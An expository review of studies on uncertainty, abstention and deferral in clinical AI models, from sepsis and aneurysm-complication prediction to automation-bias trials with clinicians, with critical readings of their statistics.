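Several days after a brain aneurysm bursts, some patients lose blood supply to part of the brain. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive-care specialists at predicting this complication. The study covered 201 patients at a Turkish hospital, 60 of whom developed the complication. The model and the specialists each made predictions from day 1 data, then with day 3 added, then with day 5 added. The model's prompt contained no labelled examples.

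The model gave false reassurance less often than either specialist, or at worst equally often. It rated 7 of the 60 patients as low risk on day 1, 3 with the day-3 data and 2 with the day-5 data. One specialist rated 7 to 9 patients as low risk, and the other 10 to 14.

But the model didn't rank patients any better than the specialists did. Its AUROC rose from 0.703 to 0.747 over the three predictions, while theirs were between 0.712 and 0.764. The model gave a low-risk rating less often (21.8% of its ratings, compared with about 40% of the specialists'), which can reduce false reassurance without any improvement in ranking. Among patients who never developed the complication, it rated 30.5% as low risk and the specialists about 53%. In a group of 141 such patients, the model would rate about 32 fewer as low risk, and those patients might have had extra scans or closer monitoring.

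Timing may also partly explain the decline from 7 cases to 2. Sixteen of the 60 patients already had documented signs of the complication by day 5, so in some of the later predictions the model may have been detecting the complication rather than forecasting it. When Ay and colleagues excluded those patients, the model's AUROC stayed between 0.700 and 0.710 at all three points.

The model's predicted risks were fairly well calibrated, although they became slightly too high as more data arrived. Their Brier scores, 0.183 to 0.189, were better than the 0.21 from giving everyone the average risk. The model's stated confidence in those risks was much less useful, averaging about 74 out of 100 when the prediction was right and 73 when it was wrong. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong. Repeating the questions wouldn't have exposed many of these errors,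 because the predicted risk for the same patient differed by only about four percentage points between runs.

A clinician might still prefer the cautious threshold, since the complication is serious and treatable, but the specialists could also have been more cautious by calling fewer patients low risk. A fairer comparison would count missed cases when the model and the specialists rate the same number of patients as low risk. With AUROCs this similar, most of the model's advantage would probably disappear.

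## Experiments on models that decline to answer

In the aneurysm study, the model and the specialists had to rate every patient, so missing fewer cases meant raising more false alarms. A model that can refer doubtful cases to a clinician might reduce both errors, but only if the cases it refers are the ones it would likely get wrong.

### Missing evidence and missing training

Suppose a patient arrives in intensive care with chest pain and breathlessness, and nobody has examined her coronary arteries yet. She could have had a heart attack or Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a temporary weakness of the heart muscle with similar symptoms. Her record doesn't contain the evidence to tell them apart, so training the model on more patients wouldn't help. Now suppose another patient's record has all the test results needed to diagnose him, but his disease first emerged after the model's training ended,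 so the model hasn't learned how to interpret them.

A check for missing evidence can easily overlook missing training, and vice versa. A program can look for missing evidence by comparing the record with a list of diagnostic criteria, but a new disease may meet the criteria for an old one, as early covid-19 could for viral pneumonia. Comparing the record with the model's training records can reveal missing training, but it would not reveal the missing evidence in the chest-pain patient's record, which looks like thousands of others.

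Researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric (chance or noise that more training data can't remove) and epistemic (what more training data could remove). A missing heart test doesn't fit well into either category, since running the test would settle the question but training on more patients wouldn't. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review, describes a less common division into vacuity (absence of evidence) and dissonance (conflicting evidence), and suggests that clinicians may find it easier to interpret.

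### ConfiDx and incomplete notes

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* introduces ConfiDx, a set of four open models with 70 billion weights each, which the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA to detect missing evidence. For each hospital note, ConfiDx has four subtasks:

1. Name the most likely disease.
2. List the evidence for it.
3. Decide whether the note contains enough evidence to be confident.
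4. If it doesn't, explain what is missing.

The researchers collected official diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. Language-model agents marked the passages in each note that met the criteria. The researchers then deleted some of those passages to create uncertain notes, and experts checked that the deletions hadn't changed the diagnosis. Half of the notes were incomplete. The training set had 17,057 notes on 12 of the diseases, so this was not a few-shot study.

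Before fine-tuning, the models almost never recognised an incomplete note. The best model flagged 5.7% of incomplete notes, and only about half of its flags were correct, which is no better than flagging at random. Fine-tuning helped a great deal on familiar diseases. The table shows how often ConfiDx flagged each type of note. The last column is calculated from the published F1 scores, and the second and third rows are averages over the four models.

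| Test notes | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, diseases in the training data | 59% to 66% | 20% to 25% |
| Minnesota, diseases in the training data | 50% | about 25% |
| Boston, six diseases kept out of training | 47% | about 42% |

On the six unfamiliar diseases, ConfiDx flagged complete notes almost as often as incomplete ones, so a flag was little help to a clinician in judging whether a note was complete. The paper describes this as fair robustness because the untuned models flagged under 5% of the incomplete notes, but ConfiDx's higher rate seems to come mostly from flagging more notes of every kind.

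ConfiDx also named the right disease in only 26% to 29% of the unfamiliar cases, and it left about 55% of the notes unflagged. Even if all of its correct diagnoses were among the unflagged notes, nearly half of those notes would still have had a wrong diagnosis. A check for missing evidence doesn't detect gaps in the model's training, because leaving a complete note unflagged counts as a success even when the diagnosis is wrong.

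Deleting sentences is also an imperfect way to imitate an incomplete record. If a doctor never ordered a test, the rest of the note will usually reflect that, but a note with one deleted result may still describe decisions based on it. ConfiDx could have learned to spot these inconsistencies, which would be less common in real records.

The researchers also trained ConfiDx on only 10% of the notes, about 1,700, and it recognised 15% of incomplete notes. When they repeated those 1,700 notes until the training set was back to its original size, it recognised 53%. Repeating notes adds no information, so the 15% result may mostly reflect too little training rather than too few labels. These figures don't show whether the model also wrongly flagged complete notes more often.

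A trial with clinicians used 200 cases of the unfamiliar diseases. The experts made a diagnosis, ConfiDx received it and produced its own output, and the experts then reconsidered. The experts alone did better than ConfiDx alone on all four subtasks. After seeing its output, one group of two experts improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% at explaining it, but their diagnoses barely improved. Some of the improvement could have come from looking at each case twice.

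ConfiDx's disagreements with the experts may be more useful than the flags. The experts were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where ConfiDx disagreed with their diagnosis (67%), but in only 10 of the 158 where it agreed (6%). Reviewing only the disagreements would have covered 28 of the experts' 38 errors. A model that is bad at diagnosing these diseases could therefore still help clinicians decide which of their own diagnoses to check.

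ConfiDx's approach is hard to apply to forecasts. No official criteria exist for deciding whether a discharge record contains enough evidence to predict celiac disease in the next year, and even with a perfect record, the outcome would depend partly on chance.

### An exam with an option to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested models on four versions of each medical multiple-choice question. The versions differed in whether the question was complete or missing its most important fact, and in whether the answers included an option to abstain. GPT-4.1 mini chose and removed the missing fact. The main reason to abstain on a complete question is that the model doesn't know the answer, and removing the key fact adds a second reason, which is missing evidence.

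The table shows results on 700 questions from AMBOSS, a private collection, with no examples in the prompt. "Wrong" means the model neither abstained nor chose the right answer.

| Model | Right: complete, no option | Abstained: complete | Abstained: fact missing | Wrong: fact missing, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 45% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
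| Phi-4 | 55% | 1% | 4% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 24% | 31% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 37% | 45% | 30% |

The four GPT models in the study never abstained on these questions, even though GPT-4.1 nano got more than half of the complete questions wrong. Qwen2.5-7B has much less knowledge than GPT-4.1 but gave fewer wrong answers when the key fact was missing, because it abstained so often. It also abstained on 37% of the complete questions, so the missing fact only slightly increased how often it abstained.

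Some of this may be due to the prompt, in which the models were told that one option was correct and asked to make their "best effort" to select it. That wording discourages abstaining. The models are also well behind today's best, and results might differ with newer ones or with a prompt that includes instructions on when to abstain.

Human reviewers checked a sample of 49 altered questions and judged that abstaining was right for 38 of them. The Qwen models under review abstained on only five of those 38 and two of the other 11.

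Adding four similar questions with answers to the prompt had mixed effects. When the key fact was missing, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 11% to 29%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 45% to 24%. The examples for these questions came from a set in which abstaining was the correct answer to a quarter of the questions, whereas the examples for complete questions never had abstaining as the correct answer. Qwen3-8B may therefore have been copying the examples rather than detecting the missing facts. A hospital that puts a few labelled patients in a prompt could likewise change how often a model abstains without making it better at identifying when it should.

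Machcha and colleagues also used conformal prediction to measure uncertainty. They used 30% of the questions to set the threshold, aimed for 90% coverage on the rest, and treated a larger set of possible answers as a sign that the model should abstain. They report that adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets more than removing the key fact did.

That comparison is partly an artefact, because an extra option raises the maximum size of the sets. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini's sets contained an average of 5.71 answers without the option and 6.71 with it, exactly one more. Those sets apparently contained every possible answer. For GPT-4.1 without step-by-step reasoning, the option added only 0.3 answers and the missing fact added 0.9.

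The larger sets don't prove that GPT-4.1's probabilities reflected the missing fact. The limit for each version seems to have been set on questions of that version. When accuracy falls, keeping 90% coverage requires a looser limit, so the sets grow anyway. A hospital that set its limit on complete records and then applied it to incomplete ones wouldn't get this adjustment.

### Passing on a case with reasons

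When a model abstains, the clinician usually learns only that the case is doubtful. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, proposed guided deferral, in which the model also gives a probability and its best reason for and against the diagnosis. In one example, a spinal scan report described a narrowed opening and a compressed nerve, which supported the diagnosis, but never named the condition, which counted against it.

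The system uses reports of lower-back scans to identify whether each of three conditions is present at each of six levels of the spine, so 100 reports provide 1,800 labelled examples. A large model generated explanations for some of these examples, and the researchers discarded explanations that contradicted the labels. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on the remaining explanations. They also trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations, and its probabilities were far better than those in the model's written answers.

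About 95% of the labels are negative, which makes poor calibration hard to detect. Expected calibration error weights each group of predictions by its size, so the confident negatives get most of the weight. Suppose 950 of 1,000 predictions fall in the lowest of ten groups and are off by 1 percentage point, while the other 50 are spread over the remaining nine groups and are off by 30. The calibration error is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.025, which looks excellent even though the 50 predictions most likely to need a clinician's attention are badly calibrated.

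Strong and colleagues propose weighting each group by

(1 − γ) × (group's share of predictions) + γ / (number of groups)

The paper sets γ to 0.3, which raises the error in this example to 0.098. For the paper's own classifier, the error was 0.01 on the usual measure and 0.08 on the new one. The new measure detects a problem that the usual one misses, but it also gives a lot of weight to groups with very few cases. If 5% of the 540 test examples are positive, there are only 27 positives across the ten groups, so much of the measured error could be due to chance.

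The system declines to answer the cases with probabilities closest to 50%. This treats a missed diagnosis and a false alarm as equally bad, unlike the thresholds in the statistics section, which depend on how harmful each error is. At a prevalence of 5%, a patient with a 20% risk is four times as likely as average to have the condition, but the system would treat "no" as a fairly safe answer.

In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who weren't spine specialists judged the 30 most uncertain test cases. They saw the model's reasons only when they disagreed with it, and could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. The reasons helped even in cases where the model was wrong. But learning that the model disagreed is useful in itself, so the reasons may not explain the whole improvement. Participants could also check the reasons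 against the report, which isn't possible in the same way with a forecast.

### Over-coverage and under-coverage

A conformal method over-covers when its prediction sets contain the true answer more often than the target rate. The sets are then larger than necessary, so a clinician has to review more cases. If the method under-covers, its sets contain the true answer less often than the target rate, and more confident answers are wrong than should be.

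Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, reviewed 106 studies of conformal prediction with language models, in medicine and many other fields. Methods that don't use the model's own probabilities, such as comparing its answers to a repeated question, had lower coverage error and smaller prediction sets on average than methods that do, contrary to what the reviewers expected. The difference was largest for open-ended answers. This is encouraging for hospitals whose model provider hides the probabilities, although repeated questions cost more. Models that also process images over-covered more than text-only models and hardly ever under-covered. Ashby and colleagues don't claim to know why, and averages over such different tasks are a poor guide to results at a particular hospital.

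Both faults can occur in the same model and cancel each other out. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether intensive-care patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital. They gave it notes from the first 24 hours and no labelled examples. They asked about each patient 30 times and calculated conformal scores from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They used half of the 1,354 patients to set the limit and the other half to test it.

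Overall coverage was 90.4%, close to the 90% target, but it was 99.7% for patients who died and only 81.1% for those who survived. GPT-4o predicted death for nearly everyone, including 87% of the survivors, so the prediction sets almost always included death, but they left out survival for 19% of the survivors. Overall coverage hid these false alarms. With a model that usually predicts survival, it could just as easily hide false reassurance.

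The 90.4% coverage also depends on an artificial mix of patients. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues removed survivors until about half of the remaining patients had died, while the original death rate was 19.3%. If coverage within each outcome group stayed the same, overall coverage at the original death rate would be about 85%. Setting a separate limit for each group would fix this, but each group would then need its own labelled patients.

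### Choosing a threshold with 50 patients

Dong and Shinnou's abstention method controls the error rate among the answers a model gives, which is closer to what a hospital wants. In an invented example, a hospital wants at most 10% of accepted answers to be wrong, so it holds back 50 labelled patients and fixes five confidence thresholds in advance. It calculates upper limits on the error rate using the Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence.

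| Answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit, one threshold | Upper limit, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 30 | 1 | 3.3% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 18.3% | 23.0% |
| 50 | 7 | 14.0% | 24.7% | 29.2% |

Based on the observed rates, the hospital would choose the threshold that accepts 40 answers, because the 7.5% error rate is below its target and only a fifth of patients go to a clinician. The two-sided 95% interval for the true error rate is 1.6% to 20.4%, even without accounting for the choice among five thresholds. If the model then answers for 800 of the next 1,000 patients, it could make from 13 to 163 errors.

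Dong and Shinnou's method would reject all five thresholds, since every upper limit on the error rate is above 10%. A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help, because accepting fewer answers leaves fewer cases for estimating the error rate. The upper limit for ten answers with no errors is higher than the limit for 40 answers with three errors. Even if the model got all 50 patients right, the limit after allowing for five thresholds would be 8.8%, so this hospital could not confirm an error rate of 5%.

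False reassurance is even harder to rule out. If 10% of the patients have the disease, about five of the 50 have it. A model that identifies all five could still miss up to 45% of future patients with the disease.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that a hospital may find hard to meet. New patients have to be exchangeable with the 50 labelled patients, and the model and its settings can't change, so the hospital would need a new set of labelled patients if the provider updated the model. The hospital also has to fix the thresholds before seeing which answers are right.

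Dong and Shinnou's experiments don't fully meet this last condition. Their program tries every confidence score in the calibration data as a threshold and doesn't divide the permitted chance of failure among them. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and must stop at the first threshold that fails. Their program keeps going after a failure, so their theorem, though sound, doesn't cover it.

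Even when the theorem applies, it counts returning no threshold as a success, so its guarantee is weaker for a hospital that does get one. On everyday reasoning questions with a 5% error target, the model Vicuna-13B got a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%.

Exchangeability is also the assumption that causes the most trouble when training is missing. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn in *SConU* that existing conformal methods often fail to identify unusual cases that break this assumption, and the error rate then has no guaranteed upper limit. If none of the 50 earlier patients had a new patient's disease, they provide no evidence about how the model handles it, yet the model's answer can still be confident enough to pass the threshold.

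### When abstaining delays care

A model that abstains on every case makes no errors but is useless. More seriously, frequent abstention can harm patients who need a quick decision. Dong and Shinnou's results on everyday reasoning questions show how much the share of answered questions can fall. The table uses the Clopper-Pearson version of their method.

| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Answered, 5% error target | Answered, 10% target | Answered, 20% target |
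|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 66% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 39% | 61% | 87% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | usually no threshold | 13% | 65% |

Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients a day and its model behaves like Llama 3.1 with a 10% target. The model refers 39 of them to clinicians. If the clinicians can review only 20 a day, the backlog grows by 19 patients every day. Each extra referral makes everyone else in the queue wait longer, which violates Chow's rule's assumption that the penalty for a referral is fixed.

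The hospital could instead refer only the 20 most doubtful cases each day. Strong and colleagues allow for this by letting the threshold depend on staffing as well as on risk. But the hospital then has to accept whatever error rate remains among the other 80. To lower that rate without referring more cases, it would need a better model.

False flags make the problem worse. A survey cited in the ConfiDx paper found that clinical information was missing in 13.6% of visits to American primary care clinics. If the best version of ConfiDx performed there as it did on familiar diseases in Boston, then in every 1,000 records it would flag about 90 of the 136 incomplete ones and about 170 complete ones, so roughly two out of three flags would be unnecessary. A flag could still speed up care by showing the clinician which test to order, but ConfiDx correctly identified only 21% to 25% of the missing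 evidence, even on familiar diseases.

How much harm a delay causes depends on what happens to the patient in the meantime. If a clinician was going to see every patient anyway, an abstention does little harm, because care continues as it would have without the model. The objection is much stronger if treatment waits for the model's answer, or if the hospital has cut staff expecting the model to handle most cases. For an emergency such as sepsis, the hospital could treat a patient as high risk until someone reviews the case, which would avoid a dangerous delay but lead to some unnecessary treatment. Lowering the confidence threshold would shorten the queue, but a hospital with 50 labelled patients couldn't tell how many more sick patients would then receive false reassurance.

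## What clinicians and hospitals do with uncertainty signals

A referral helps the patient only if the clinician who receives it makes a better decision than the model would have. Warning her that the model is unsure seems most useful for rare diseases. A hospital doctor who has treated hundreds of people with pneumonia will often notice when a model's diagnosis of pneumonia doesn't fit. But she may never have treated anyone with tularaemia, and the model has probably learned from very few such patients, so a warning would give her information she couldn't get from her own experience.

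An experiment supports part of this argument, that people rely on a model more when they know less. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

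Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public to look for animals in photos from wildlife cameras. Seeing a model's prediction raised participants' agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when they were unsure of their own answer and by 4.5 points when they were confident.

The same experiment also shows a weakness in the argument. Without seeing the predictions, participants correctly judged 66.3% of the images the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. If doctors and models struggle with the same diseases, a model that correctly refers a case of tularaemia may pass it to somebody who can't diagnose it either. The warning would then help mainly by prompting another test or a call to a specialist.

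### Wrong advice without a warning

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

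Physicians offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the average probably includes some physicians who never saw the flawed advice. Training in the weaknesses of language models wasn't enough to protect those who did see it.

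### Signals that clinicians ignore or misread

A confidence score is the simplest warning. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed scores to 28 health professionals in an online experiment on breast cancer. Low scores made participants slower and less likely to agree with the model. High scores increased their trust, but participants relied on the model too much and became less accurate. Such overreliance is a risk with a model trained on few labels, because the model is likely to be overconfident.

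Other experts paid less attention to the scores. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw images of blood cells with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. No group judged the same images without scores, so the scores may still have prevented some errors.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured how sure clinicians were of their own diagnoses. When they could see the model's certainty, their confidence averaged 7.82 for its confident predictions and 7.69 for its uncertain ones. When they couldn't see it, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47. Showing the model's certainty therefore widened the gap by only about 0.06 points.

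Physicians can also use the sources that some systems show to judge whether an answer is reliable. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers and citations, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

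The citations did contain useful information. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But the citations also made CORA's errors more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support CORA, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. The citations may account for only part of this difference, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may be more likely to think that a source supports it.

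### "The model defers to you"

A hospital could avoid misread scores by hiding doubtful predictions. Developers usually estimate the benefit of hiding them by assuming that clinicians will handle these cases as they would without a model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, most of them in hospital medicine, from nine US states.

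The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of them. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every patient required three decisions. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each clinician treated three patients without AI.
2. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned the clinicians to one of two groups.
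3. Both groups treated six more patients with AI predictions. For three of these patients, the model had at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful.
4. One group saw every prediction. In place of the marked ones, the other group saw the message "the model defers to you".

The table covers only the conditions with marked predictions, nearly all of which were wrong.

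| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions replaced by the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians didn't give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians who saw the message missed 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy without AI. Missed treatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure, so patients could fare worse despite the small recovery in accuracy.

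Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the remaining predictions may have drawn their attention. If the model rates pneumonia as likely and defers on heart failure, a clinician may treat only the pneumonia.

This second explanation would also fit Bondi and colleagues' more encouraging result. Their participants answered one question per image, so no other prediction could distract them. On images the model had deferred, accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with a message saying only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy on average, so a hospital that wants a fresh opinion should probably hide the doubtful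 prediction.

Experience with AI may help too. The message raised the share of missed treatments by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 among those who hadn't. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians.

A few-shot model would probably do worse than the one in this trial. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they hid every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A hospital with 50 labelled patients would miss some wrong predictions and hide more right ones.

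### CoDoC and the choice of when to defer

When a model is uncertain about a case, referring it to a clinician makes sense only if the clinician is less likely to be wrong. CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, accounts for this by learning from the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis in past cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of a paper published in 2023, describes the method.

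Suppose a breast-screening model gives a woman a score low enough to count as "no cancer". Referring women with that score will find some cancers that the model missed, but the radiologists will also recall some healthy women. CoDoC's objective implies that it should refer them if

λ × (share of women with cancer who have this score and whom radiologists recall) > (1 − λ) × (share of healthy women who have this score and whom radiologists recall)

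where λ is the weight on finding cancers rather than avoiding false alarms. The first share is hard to estimate when there are few cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues warn that thresholds chosen directly from few positive cases are noisy and may fail on new patients, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. CoDoC referred doubtful cases to the usual process of two readers and an arbitrator. The researchers report that this produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process alone and reduced workload by 66%, without missing more cancers. The published specificities, 96.1% and 96.9%, imply a reduction in false positives closer to 20%. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved results with three of five commercial models.

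One of the American tests comes close to a few-shot problem because only 61 of its 14,148 breast exams showed cancer. The exams were split evenly between training and testing, so CoDoC had about 30 cancers from which to learn when to refer a case, although the underlying model had been trained separately. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, and its specificity was 90.9% compared with their 84.5%.

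A sensitivity of 96.7% matches detecting 29 of 30 cancers, which gives a 95% interval from 83% to nearly 100%. An exam counted as cancer only if a biopsy found cancer within 120 days, so most cancers that the radiologists missed would have counted as healthy. This inflates the radiologists' sensitivity, and also CoDoC's on the cases it referred to them.

All of these tests used decisions that radiologists had already made without CoDoC, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the settings "hypothetical". The results depend on the assumption that Jabbour and colleagues found to be false for respiratory failure, so CoDoC's benefit in a working clinic could be smaller or larger.

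### NYUTron in live use

From January to April 2022, Jiang and colleagues ran NYUTron, a readmission model that never abstains, on discharge notes as doctors signed them, without using its predictions to change care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by a readmission within 30 days. NYUTron identified 2,692 of these, a recall of 82.3%, with a precision of 20.6%. Its AUROC was 0.787.

These figures imply that it flagged about 13,100 discharges (45% of the total), of which about 10,400 were false alarms. Of the patients it didn't flag, 579 (3.6%) returned. Patients with low scores were therefore at lower risk, but a hospital could hardly give special attention to nearly half of its patients.

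Six physicians then reviewed 100 randomly chosen readmissions that NYUTron had predicted. They judged that 61 were unplanned and 27 had been preventable at discharge. If 27% of all the correct flags were for preventable readmissions, then only about one flag in 18, counting false alarms, was for a preventable readmission. The true share could be lower, because readmissions may look more preventable to reviewers who know they happened.

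NYUTron predicted an average readmission probability of 82% for planned readmissions and 32% for unplanned ones. A hospital that acted only on the highest scores would mostly find patients it already expected back, so those scores were not the most useful ones.

Referring the doubtful cases to doctors might not have helped either. In an earlier test on 20 discharge summaries, 11 of them from patients who were later readmitted, the median physician identified half of the readmissions and NYUTron identified nine of the 11, with the same false alarm rate. The test was very small, but there was no sign in it that the physicians could have corrected NYUTron's errors.

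### COMPOSER and indeterminate patients

COMPOSER, a system for predicting sepsis, has been in use in two San Diego emergency departments since December 2022. Its neural network predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from vital signs, lab results and other coded data. Before making a prediction, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data don't resemble the examples closely enough, it labels the case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) tested COMPOSER on records from two US health systems.

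COMPOSER returned an indeterminate result for about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. The rates were higher in intensive care (25% to 28% without sepsis, 12% to 14% with it) than in emergency departments (14% to 16% without, 7% to 10% with). COMPOSER makes new predictions as data arrive, so an indeterminate result was rarely final. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had indeterminate results in every relevant window.

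At the second health system, COMPOSER had 78% to 85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network. The ordinary network lacked more than the ability to abstain, so some of this improvement may come from COMPOSER's other components. In intensive care, the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with 85% fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity unless the researchers counted the two measures differently.

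The 2021 paper acknowledges that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. It suggests dividing the indeterminate label into categories, so that missing data could prompt a lab test, for example. In the San Diego system, nurses got an alert when a patient's score was above a threshold. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe no separate message for indeterminate patients. A patient whom COMPOSER couldn't assess would apparently look the same to a nurse as one with a low score, and the lack of an alert could falsely reassure her.

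The alerts seem to have been manageable. Each nurse got an average of 1.65 per month. Nurses chose the option to notify a doctor immediately in over half of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without responding. The hospitals had surveyed nurses about their needs and revised the alert before introducing it, which may have helped.

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before COMPOSER's alerts began with 1,152 from the first five months of use. In the second group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for season, age, illness and other factors predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of 22 deaths.

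The evidence for that benefit is promising but weak. The death rate fell from 10.3% before the alerts to 9.5% after, a drop smaller than its standard error. More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical model's prediction that deaths would have risen without the alerts. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant reduction.

The definition of sepsis may also be a problem because it required a blood culture and several days of antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to order these for milder cases, the death rate would fall even if treatment didn't improve. The number of sepsis patients did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but the second period was mostly winter and spring, and average severity at the onset of sepsis didn't change.

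Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study can't show whether abstaining contributed, because it tested the alert system as a whole. Its main results also don't include how often COMPOSER labelled patients indeterminate in live use.

### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

COMPOSER-LLM handles uncertainty near the alert threshold by consulting a second model instead of a clinician. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, ran it in the same two emergency departments. It works as follows:

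1. If COMPOSER's score is 0.75 or more, the system issues an alert.
2. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model Mixtral 8x7B searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it.
3. A separate calculator uses those signs to rank the 19 conditions by probability.
4. The system issues an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the language model has also found a suspected bacterial infection.

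COMPOSER-LLM called the language model only about ten times a day. The study included 754 emergency visits between May 1 and June 15, 2024, 139 of them by patients with sepsis. COMPOSER alone and COMPOSER-LLM both detected 70.8% of the sepsis cases, but the reported precision was 25.1% for COMPOSER and 58.2% for COMPOSER-LLM. These figures imply about 290 false alarms for COMPOSER and 70 for COMPOSER-LLM.

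The scoring rule makes this comparison unreliable. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. By the paper's description, a patient without sepsis could therefore trigger an alert that didn't count as false, so the share of correct alerts a nurse would see could be well below 58.2%.

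Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Those alerts might still have been useful. But staff saw none of the system's alerts, so the study can't show whether they would have changed anyone's treatment.

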